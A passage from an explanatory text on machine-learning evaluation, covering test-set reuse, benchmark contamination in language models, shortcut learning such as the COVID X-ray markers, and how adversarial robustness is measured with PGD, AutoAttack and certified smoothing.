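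The slopes do not mean that better classifiers cope better with harder images. As a possible illustration, not as the true explanation, Recht and colleagues sketch a statistical model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill. The chance of a correct answer rises along a cumulative bell curve as skill increases relative to difficulty. Converted to that scale, the three CIFAR-10 drops in the table are 0.45, 0.47 and 0.45. A test that is harder by the same amount for every classifier would produce such similar drops. It would also produce smaller drops in accuracy for better classifiers, because a classifier near 100% has few borderline images to get wrong.

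Small choices in selecting images can move scores this much. For ImageNet, the researchers recorded what share of people picked each image as an example of its class, and they built three tests from the same pool of correctly labelled images. Models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test when the average share was 93%, and about 12 points lower when it was 73%. The researchers used the 73% version as the main test because the share for the original images was similar, at 71%. This measure therefore does not explain why the main test was harder than the original, and the cause remained unknown. On CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images that were hardest for the models as on the old ones. One CIFAR-10 model trained to resist small deliberate changes to images lost about as much accuracy as other models with the same original score.

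The rebuilt tests cannot rule out that reusing a test set inflates every model's score by the same amount. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, offers a cleaner comparison because it splits each test set into a public and a private part, normally at random. Competitors see their public score after each submission, but the private score decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. It found little or no sign that competitors had overfitted to the public part, and even among the top submissions the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions mostly had very small test sets or a split that was not random.

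One likely reason is that researchers don't search by guessing at random. Their models resemble each other, and Recht and colleagues found that many made the same errors on CIFAR-10, so there are fewer ways to fit a test set by accident than the number of submissions suggests. Some risk remains, however. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for good training settings and found that over-tuning did some harm in about 40% of them. Still, Roelofs and colleagues suspect that distribution shift is a more pressing problem than test-set reuse, and the evidence from image benchmarks supports this view.

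### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. It can distort a score more directly than reuse, because the training data may contain the answers. Language models are especially prone to contamination because developers train them on a large share of the text on the internet. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways that test questions get into training data. Web crawlers pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. Developers may also train a model further on exercises that resemble the benchmark, and some include test questions on purpose to improve the model's ranking.

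Anyone who has the training data can search it for runs of words that also occur in the test. This misses paraphrases and translations, so some developers also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Companies often do not disclose their training data, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so outsiders usually cannot do either and have to look for signs in the model's behaviour that it was trained on the test.

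In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) reviews several ways to detect whether a model was trained on test questions. A researcher can give the model the beginning of a question and see whether it produces the rest word for word. Another method is to check the words in a passage that the model rates least probable, since a text that was not in the training data usually contains some words with very low probability. Researchers can also test whether the model rates the benchmark's published question order as more probable than a shuffled one, which would not be expected of a model that was not trained on the benchmark file. Detection can become harder after developers train a model further for use as an assistant.

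Detecting contamination does not show how much it raised the score. One way to estimate this is to remove the suspect questions and score the model again. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on a family of small language models, did this, using word overlap and embeddings to find the questions. Most benchmark scores changed by no more than 2.5 points, and several rose slightly. This is only partly reassuring, because the check may miss some copies, and the remaining questions may be easier or harder than those removed.

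A better option is to write new questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems from 2021, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. (This is not the Zhang who trained networks on random labels.) Human writers produced 2,108 candidate problems without help from language models. The team dropped those that failed quality checks, then selected 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8k to form a new set called GSM1k.

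The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard, so this was tested in several ways. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Under a time limit, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones. Two language models that predate GSM8k's publication scored about the same on both sets.

Some of the models available in 2024 scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. With 1,205 problems, chance can move a score of 80% by about 2 points either way, so a small drop for one model could be due to chance. But nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new set, which is harder to explain by chance. Models that gave the old test questions a higher probability also tended to have larger drops, as expected if they had partly memorised those questions.

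The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered the data more carefully, or the models may have been able to solve such problems whether or not they had been trained on them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and a company would be unlikely to clean the data for just one model. Even a contaminated model could do more than recall memorised answers. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

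These results are dated, because the models are old and the team had promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest. Singh's experiment is more recent and measures the effect of exposure directly. He created 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The correct answer depended on an arbitrary private fact, so a model could not work it out through skill. He then trained two versions of each language model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, so that for every task one version had been trained on the relevant fact and the other had not. The table shows accuracy with and without that training, and how much of the gain remained when he reworded the task or changed its structure.

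| Model | Task type | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain in points | Gain after rewording | Gain after restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Rewording removed almost none of the gain, so a developer who filters out only exact copies may leave much of it. The sizes of the gains do not carry over to other benchmarks, so nobody can correct a published score by subtracting a standard number of points. Each fact appeared 64 times in training, the gains varied threefold between settings, and a strong model could often answer questions on an ordinary test correctly without exposure.

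Many benchmark creators now keep some questions private or replace them regularly. This helps, but *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted questions can leak indirectly, for instance when developers train one model on another's output.

### Shortcuts that pass the test

A fresh, uncontaminated test can still mislead if it comes from the same source as the training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes.

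Nothing in the training images favoured shape over position, although people expect a classifier to use shape. A rule that counted white pixels would have worked too, because the moons were smaller.

Overfitting, in the strict sense, means learning accidents of the training examples. These accidents do not recur in held-back examples, so overfitting shows up in the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test error. Relying on position is not overfitting in this sense, because position predicted the label throughout the source, including in the test images. A model that follows the position rule perfectly has no training or test error, and so no gap, but its error is 50% once the shapes can appear anywhere. More images from the same source would not help, because they would all follow the same rule.

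Geirhos and colleagues describe similar cases in larger systems, such as some image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but fail on cows at a beach. They argue that much larger data sets usually still contain cues like the grass. Deep learning alone is not at fault. A convolutional network, which looks for the same local patterns everywhere in an image, could not have used the position rule, and animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues report an anecdote in which rats seemed to tell colours apart in a maze until experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

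### Equal scores, different behaviour

Sometimes a shortcut raises the test score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks carried information about the doctors' judgement that the image itself might not contain, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse. In other cases, several models get the same score but only some would work in other settings. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data.

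Their simplest example is an epidemic. In the standard model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β per day and stay infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, and early case counts reveal only that difference. Growth of 0.2 per day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 4.5% in the second. Testing the two forecasts on more early data would not tell them apart.

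To look for the same problem in deep networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On the ordinary test, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's ordinary score did not reliably predict its performance on altered images.

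The seed explains only part of the failure. All 50 classifiers did badly on pixelated images, losing 56 points on average. The differences between them were small compared with that loss, so choosing the best one would have recovered little of it. The experiment suggests that chance affects some behaviour the ordinary test doesn't measure. It is weaker evidence that chance is the main reason models fail under distribution shift.

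Chance in training can affect a model's other behaviour more than its test score. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and the versions' accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%. But the correlation between each version's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. In a similar experiment, ten versions of a model that detects eye disease varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the ordinary test. A skin-condition model's accuracy on individual skin types also varied between versions, but small samples could explain much of that variation.

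Underspecification is a more hopeful case than the ink marks. If equally accurate models differ in how much they rely on a shortcut, developers can look for the ones that rely on it less without giving up accuracy on the original test. If the shortcut raises the score, they have to change the data or accept a lower score.

### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers announced networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a typical system to see what it had learned.

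Their first data set followed common practice at the time. It had 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19, gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 X-rays of patients without it from a single American hospital. Every systematic difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly, even if it had nothing to do with the lungs. The second data set was meant to be better because all its images came from one region of Spain, but the positive and negative images still came from separate collections, taken at different times and partly at different hospitals.

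The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. DeGrave and colleagues report these results:

| Training data | AUC on held-back images from the same data set | AUC on the other data set |
|---|---|---|
| Data set I (international and American) | 0.992 | 0.76 |
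| Data set II (Spanish) | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The model trained on the first data set lost about half of its advantage over guessing when it was tested on the second. Simpler models, including a logistic regression, lost as much, so the size of the network did not explain the drop. The two data sets might also have defined a positive case differently, since patients can test positive without visible signs in the lungs. But the drop persisted when the team counted only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

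To find the cues, they mapped which parts of each image influenced the prediction most. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the edges of the image or the small markers that radiographers use to show left and right. The style of these markers differed between the collections. They then swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half for the negative image, but fell only from almost 100% to about 99% for the positive image. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size generally had much less effect. This test on one pair of images shows that the marker can sway the model, but not how often it decides the result.

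The models had also learned something about the disease. The team trained another network to make negative images look positive. This network changed the markers and the image borders, but it also made the lungs cloudier, as the disease does. The original models usually classified the altered images as positive.

The usual precautions against overfitting could not have caught this. DeGrave and colleagues held back images, kept each patient's images together in one part of the data, and chose the version from each training run that did best on held-back validation images. All the held-back images had the same markers and borders as the training images, so this selection favoured models that used the shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues call the difference in performance between the two data sets a generalisation gap, which is a broader use of the term. The gap in the strict sense, between training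 images and held-back images from the same collections, had to be small because the error on those held-back images was close to zero.

A test on data from another hospital is more demanding, but it can still make a model look better than it is. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both data sets. If either is related to the diagnosis in both places, a model can use it to pass the external test. The AUC of 0.76 may therefore overstate how much the model had learned about the disease, and the researchers attribute only a minority of its performance to genuine signs of COVID-19.

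Better data collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether a particular image property, such as sharpness or contrast, reveals the diagnosis. It did in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals put together. Such a test can only rule out the cues it looks for. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek say that each hospital should contribute both positive and negative images, and that clinicians should help identify misleading cues. Janizek adds that changing the data had a considerable effect, while changing the network's design had little. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that shortcuts also affect X-ray models for other diseases.

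### What a test score supports, and what further tests add

A score on an uncontaminated test is evidence of a model's average accuracy on more data from the same source. Comparisons between models seem to carry over to new data better than the scores do. ResNet-152 beat AlexNet on both the original and new versions of ImageNet, although both models scored more than 11 points lower on the new images. When models have nearly equal scores, those scores are a poor guide to how the models will behave under different conditions.

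Claims about particular groups need separate results for each group. A model can be right 95% of the time overall but only 60% of the time for a group that makes up a tenth of the cases, if it is right about 99% of the time for everyone else. Reporting the accuracy for the worst-scoring group would reveal this gap, provided that group has enough cases. The skin-condition test had only 109 images for one skin type, so a measured accuracy of 80% could be off by 7 or 8 points either way.

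To claim that a model works at a new hospital or with a new camera, developers need test data from that hospital or camera. D'Amour and colleagues also recommend changing one feature that should not affect the prediction and checking whether the prediction changes, as in the marker swap. This test can establish that a model relies on a cue, whereas a lower score at a new hospital only suggests it. Developers can repeat the tests on several versions of the model trained with different random seeds to see whether a good result was luck.

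These tests can't be used to estimate how often a model will fail in use. Geirhos and colleagues recommend choosing tests on which most current models struggle, which helps find weaknesses but can make failures look more common than they are in practice. A model that passes such tests may also look more reliable than it is, because it may still rely on a cue that nobody thought to vary. The most direct evidence that a model will work in a given clinic is a trial on that clinic's patients, and the result may stop applying when the equipment or the patients change.

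Even such a trial measures only average-case reliability, and worst-case reliability requires a different kind of test.

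## How is vulnerability to adversarial examples measured?

Researchers usually measure resistance to adversarial examples by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can try every allowed change to an image, so most published figures come from attacks that search for one that makes the model misclassify it. A weak attack can miss such changes and make a model look more robust than it is, as happened with many published defences.

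### Robust accuracy and the budget

Let Δ be the set of allowed changes. For n test inputs x with correct labels y,

robust accuracy = (number of inputs for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ in Δ) / n.

The attacker may always leave an input unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs classified correctly. No attack can change the output of a model that labels every image "cat", but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%, because 10% of the images are cats.

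The set Δ normally contains every change whose size is at most ε. The L-infinity norm defines size as the largest change to any single number in the input. The L2 norm defines it as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total, each stored as a whole number from 0 to 255. The standard L-infinity budget is 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an attacker may raise or lower every value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. The usual L2 budget of 0.5, on the same scale, instead limits the overall size of the change. An attacker could change one value by 127, or all 3,072 values by about 2 each. Each budget allows some changes that the other forbids, so robust accuracies under different norms are not comparable.

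These budgets are conventions. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that researchers choose them so that the correct label should stay the same. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier has no good reason to react to changes smaller than 1/255, because an 8-bit image cannot record them. A budget of 8/255 is eight times as large and depends instead on a judgement about what people would still recognise. A budget above 0.5 makes the test pointless, because the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

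### Searching for the worst change

Even if values change only in whole steps, the L-infinity budget allows up to 17 settings for each of an image's 3,072 values, so the number of possible altered images can have about 3,780 digits. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method is fast in every case.

Attackers therefore use the gradient to guide their search. The one-step method behind the panda example moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. It would find the worst change if the loss rose in a straight line, but in a deep network the best direction can change along the way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

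next image = Π(current image + α · sign(gradient of the loss at the current image))

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. With a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, a value that started at 100 and has reached 108 would next move to 110, and the projection would return it to 108. The search often starts from a random point within the budget, and the attacker can repeat it from other points.

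Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran both kinds of search on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attacks:

| Attack with a budget of 8 steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One gradient step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The network was the same in every row, and only the search improved. Each figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better search might find more failures. Stopping after one step would have overstated the network's robustness by at least 10 points.

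To check whether PGD was missing perturbations with a higher loss, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at similar losses, and they conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better. Their network has remained fairly robust to stronger attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, measured a robust accuracy of 44.04% on a version with a clean accuracy of 87.14%.

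On other networks, however, PGD can fail in the same way from every starting point. The usual loss depends on the probability the network gives to the correct label, and its gradient shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches 1. Suppose there are two labels and the network's score for the correct one is 50 higher than for the other. The probability of the other label is then about 2 × 10⁻²², which the computer in effect rounds to zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point.

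Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. An attack with the usual loss lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, but an attack with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the network's scores lowered it to 41.16%. Dividing all the scores by a constant also made the attack with the usual loss much more effective, even though it didn't change any of the network's predictions.

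### Defences that hid their gradients

A defence can also block the gradient search without removing the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. None had been proven robust, but all were supposed to withstand attackers who knew everything about the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within each original paper's threat model.

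One of these defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten positions, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the value usually leaves the row as it was, and a slightly larger one flips a digit, so the encoding has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues passed the image through the real encoding but calculated the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth ramp, which was good enough to guide the search. For defences that altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

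| Defence | Data | Accuracy in the original paper's attack | Accuracy in the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (cleans the image with a generative model) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Used alone, adversarial training, which means training on the worst changes an attack can find, kept 47% accuracy at the same budget. Adding thermometer encoding therefore made the network less robust, apparently because the combined version was trained against a weaker attack. The two defences that did not hide their gradients were both forms of adversarial training.

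Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs, all of them results that a properly working attack should not produce:

- One gradient step succeeds more often than many steps.
- An attacker who cannot see inside the network does better than one who can.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
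- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The original tests of thermometer encoding showed one of these signs. A direct attack lowered the network's accuracy only to 80%, but adversarial examples made for a different network lowered it to 67%.

A defence can hide its gradients without showing any of these signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise the habit of treating the list as a conclusive test. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case, and recommended adaptive attacks, which are tailored to how a particular defence works. Even many failed attacks cannot prove that a defence is robust, because a single successful one would refute the claim.

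### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take time, and their results depend on the attacker's skill. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks into a fixed package, AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and the other with the scale-invariant loss. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail.

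Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 published models that always give the same output for the same image. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. The robust accuracy of one defence for handwritten digits fell from 64.25% to zero.

Using a variety of attacks mattered. The most dependable of the four came within 12 points of the best single attack on every model, but each of the other three fell short of the best by about 59 points or more on at least one model. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

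RobustBench is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness. RobustBench fixes the data, norm and maximum perturbation size, so its figures are easier to compare than those from separate papers. It excludes networks that have zero gradients, give random outputs or run an optimisation for every input, because no standard attack tests them reliably. The leaderboard therefore cannot show whether any excluded defence is good.

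RobustBench displays a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have run, because such a drop suggests hidden gradients. Croce and colleagues added the warning after testing a network with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack measured 18.5%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered that to 7.4%. The leaderboard also accepts lower results from outside researchers.

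AutoAttack is still in standard use. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) use it with the 8/255 budget in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, and they too describe the result as an upper bound. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews the literature and cites a newer attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. It also describes a repeat of the 2018 failures. Several researchers had proposed using a diffusion model to remove adversarial changes, but this defence failed once attackers computed its gradients correctly.

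### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no change within some radius alters a prediction, so it provides a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one digit classifier, this lower bound is close to the upper bound found by attacks. Croce and Hein cite a proof that the classifier's robust accuracy is at least 93.32% with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, and AutoAttack showed that it is at most 93.96%.

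Such proofs are hard to obtain for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the difficulty by proving something about a modified classifier. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image many times, run the network on every noisy copy, and return the most common label. Suppose the network gives the top label with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. The smoothed classifier then returns the same label for every change with an L2 size below

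R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, and R is 0.64.

The proof works because a small change to the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap, so the share of copies with the top label cannot drop suddenly. With two labels, the share drops fastest if the network separates them by a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. In the example, it would then fall from 90% to 61% for a change of size 0.5, and reach 50% at 0.64, where the label loses its majority. No network can do worse than this, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's design, and nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone.

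In practice, Cohen and colleagues had to estimate the probabilities. They used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet image and left up to a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Even when every copy gets the same label, this number of copies cannot certify a radius beyond about 3.8σ. Larger radii therefore require more noise, which makes images harder to classify. On 500 ImageNet images, the results included:

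| L2 radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small for such large images. A change of size 1.0 could alter 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each, or all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image by less than one step each. RobustBench's L-infinity budget for ImageNet, 4/255, allows changes with an L2 size of up to about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that certifies regions of other shapes, and reports negative results about smoothing.

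The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. In everyday use, it can run on far fewer noisy copies and decline to answer when no label is clearly ahead. An attacker who cannot change the smoothed classifier's answer may still be able to make it decline, which could matter in a system that always needs an answer.

### Probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a prediction stays correct after a random change, so unlike robust accuracy it reflects how common harmful changes are. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two measures on 229 models. The table shows two versions of the same CIFAR-10 network. The last two columns give average probabilistic robustness when every pixel value changes by a random amount up to the stated limit.

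| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Random changes up to 0.03 | Random changes up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

AutoAttack found an error-causing change for every image the standard network had classified correctly. Yet random changes of up to 0.03, close to the 8/255 budget, caused errors only about 2% of the time.

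The random-change columns count only images that the network classified correctly before noise was added, which makes the less accurate network look better by comparison. If noise rarely corrects a mistake, multiplying each figure by the network's clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all images it classifies correctly under noise. At the 0.03 limit, this share is about 93% for the standard network and 84% for the adversarially trained one, so the standard network does better under mild noise. At 0.12, the shares are about 45% and 80%, so the adversarially trained network does better.

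The PRBench paper argues that probabilistic robustness is often more relevant in practice, because many applications only need the risk of failure to stay below an acceptable level. This is reasonable for accidental disturbances if the random changes in the test resemble those the system meets in use. The score depends on the type of noise; at a limit of 0.08, the standard network scored 76% with uniform noise but 62% with Gaussian noise. Probabilistic robustness is a poor guide to security, because an attacker does not choose changes at random.

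### Changes outside the budget

All these measures apply only to the changes the tester chose to include. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply when changes slightly larger than that were allowed. Robustness to one type of change also may not carry over to another. Talluri summarises a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the tester could pick the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

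Some changes that people barely notice are far outside the standard budgets. Rotating a picture slightly, or shifting it by one pixel, can turn a black pixel at the edge of an object white, a change of 255 steps where the budget allows 8. A sticker changes only a few pixels, but by a large amount. With physical objects, the attacker controls the object's appearance rather than the pixel values, and the change has to work from different distances and angles. Croce and colleagues consider robustness to small norm-limited changes necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in real use.

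Text needs a different definition of a small change, because a word can't be altered by 3%. Counting edited letters doesn't work well because the count doesn't track meaning. "Terrible" and "terrific" differ in three letters but have opposite meanings, while "film" and "movie" share only two letters and are often interchangeable. Testers have to decide which rewordings preserve the meaning, and a text model's measured robustness depends on that decision as well as on the strength of the attack.

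## Why do adversarial examples exist?

Researchers have proposed five main explanations of adversarial examples: overfitting, near-linear behaviour, predictive patterns that people do not use, crowded internal representations, and the shape of the regions that networks assign to each class. The evidence counts most clearly against overfitting. The other four have some experimental support and are largely compatible, because they describe different parts of the same process. The cause affects what one can conclude about deep learning. More data should make adversarial examples rarer if they come from accidents of the training data, but it would not remove patterns that really do predict the label.

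### Overfitting

Overfitting was a plausible explanation for adversarial examples. A network with millions of parameters can fit accidental patterns in its training data, which might cause errors in small regions between the training examples, much as Bishop's ninth-degree polynomial swings between its ten points. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, early explanations attributed adversarial examples to extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with too little regularisation. If these explanations were right, separately trained networks should err in different regions, and an image altered to fool one network should rarely fool another.

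The experiment with two halves of the training digits was already evidence against this. Szegedy and colleagues also passed altered training digits between models of different designs. The table shows how often three of the models made mistakes. Linear classifier B, which had a stronger weight penalty than A, appears only as a target of the attack.

| Change to the digits | Average size | Linear classifier A | Network with 100 units per hidden layer | Network with 200 units per hidden layer |
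|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at classifier A | 0.062 | 100% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Aimed at classifier B | 0.1 | 87.1% | 35.9% | 27.3% |
| Aimed at the 100-unit network | 0.058 | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

Changes designed to fool classifier B made the two neural networks misclassify about a third of the digits, while random noise of the same size caused no errors. Classifier B had not measurably overfitted, since its test error of 9.4% was slightly below its training error of 10%. Still, several figures in the table are below 10%, so much of each model's vulnerability was specific to that model, and chance in training may explain part of it.

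Averaging the predictions of many networks should cancel out quirks that differ between them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks with different random seeds and combined their predictions. An attack on the whole group still caused errors on 91.1% of test digits, and an attack designed for just one member caused errors on 87.9%.

### Near-linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, not because they are too irregular. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an attacker may change each of n values by up to ε, and the weights have an average size of m. The attacker does the most damage by moving every value in the direction given by the sign of its weight:

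largest change in the score = ε · m · n

Suppose each of the n = 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has a weight of size m = 0.02, and an attacker can change each value by up to ε = 8/255. If the attacker aligns the changes so that they all lower the score, it can fall by ε · m · n, or about 1.9. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical effect would be ε · m · √n, or about 0.03. Suppose the score is the log-odds of the correct label, which the model gives a probability of 80%. The aligned changes would lower this probability to 37%, while random ones would typically move it by less than one percentage point. Aligned changes have √n times the effect of random ones, which is about 55 times for CIFAR-10 and 388 times for an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values.

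Deep networks are nonlinear, but engineers build them from parts that behave almost linearly over wide ranges because such networks are easier to train. The success of the one-step attack, which treats the loss as linear, is evidence that this near-linearity explains adversarial examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit progressively further in the attack direction, the network's class scores also changed almost linearly. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error misclassified 99% of them after adversarial changes of 0.25 per pixel.

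Linear behaviour also explains some of the transfer of adversarial examples between models. Models trained on similar data learn similar weights, so a change that aligns with one model's weights partly aligns with another's. When a deep network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an altered digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The figure was only 54.3% for the deep network and a radial basis function network, a less linear model that responds strongly only near particular stored patterns. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour was a major cause of transfer but did not explain all of it.

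PGD's many small steps reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained more than one large step did, which would not happen if the loss rose in a straight line. Salvatore and colleagues cite the strength of such repeated attacks as evidence that curvature matters too. They also cite Tanay and Griffin, who argued that linearity is not sufficient and that the boundary between classes must also tilt so that it lies close to the data. Linearity can explain how small changes add up, but not why training gives weight to patterns too faint for people to notice.

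### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that these faint patterns help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and f shifted to average zero, they call a feature useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

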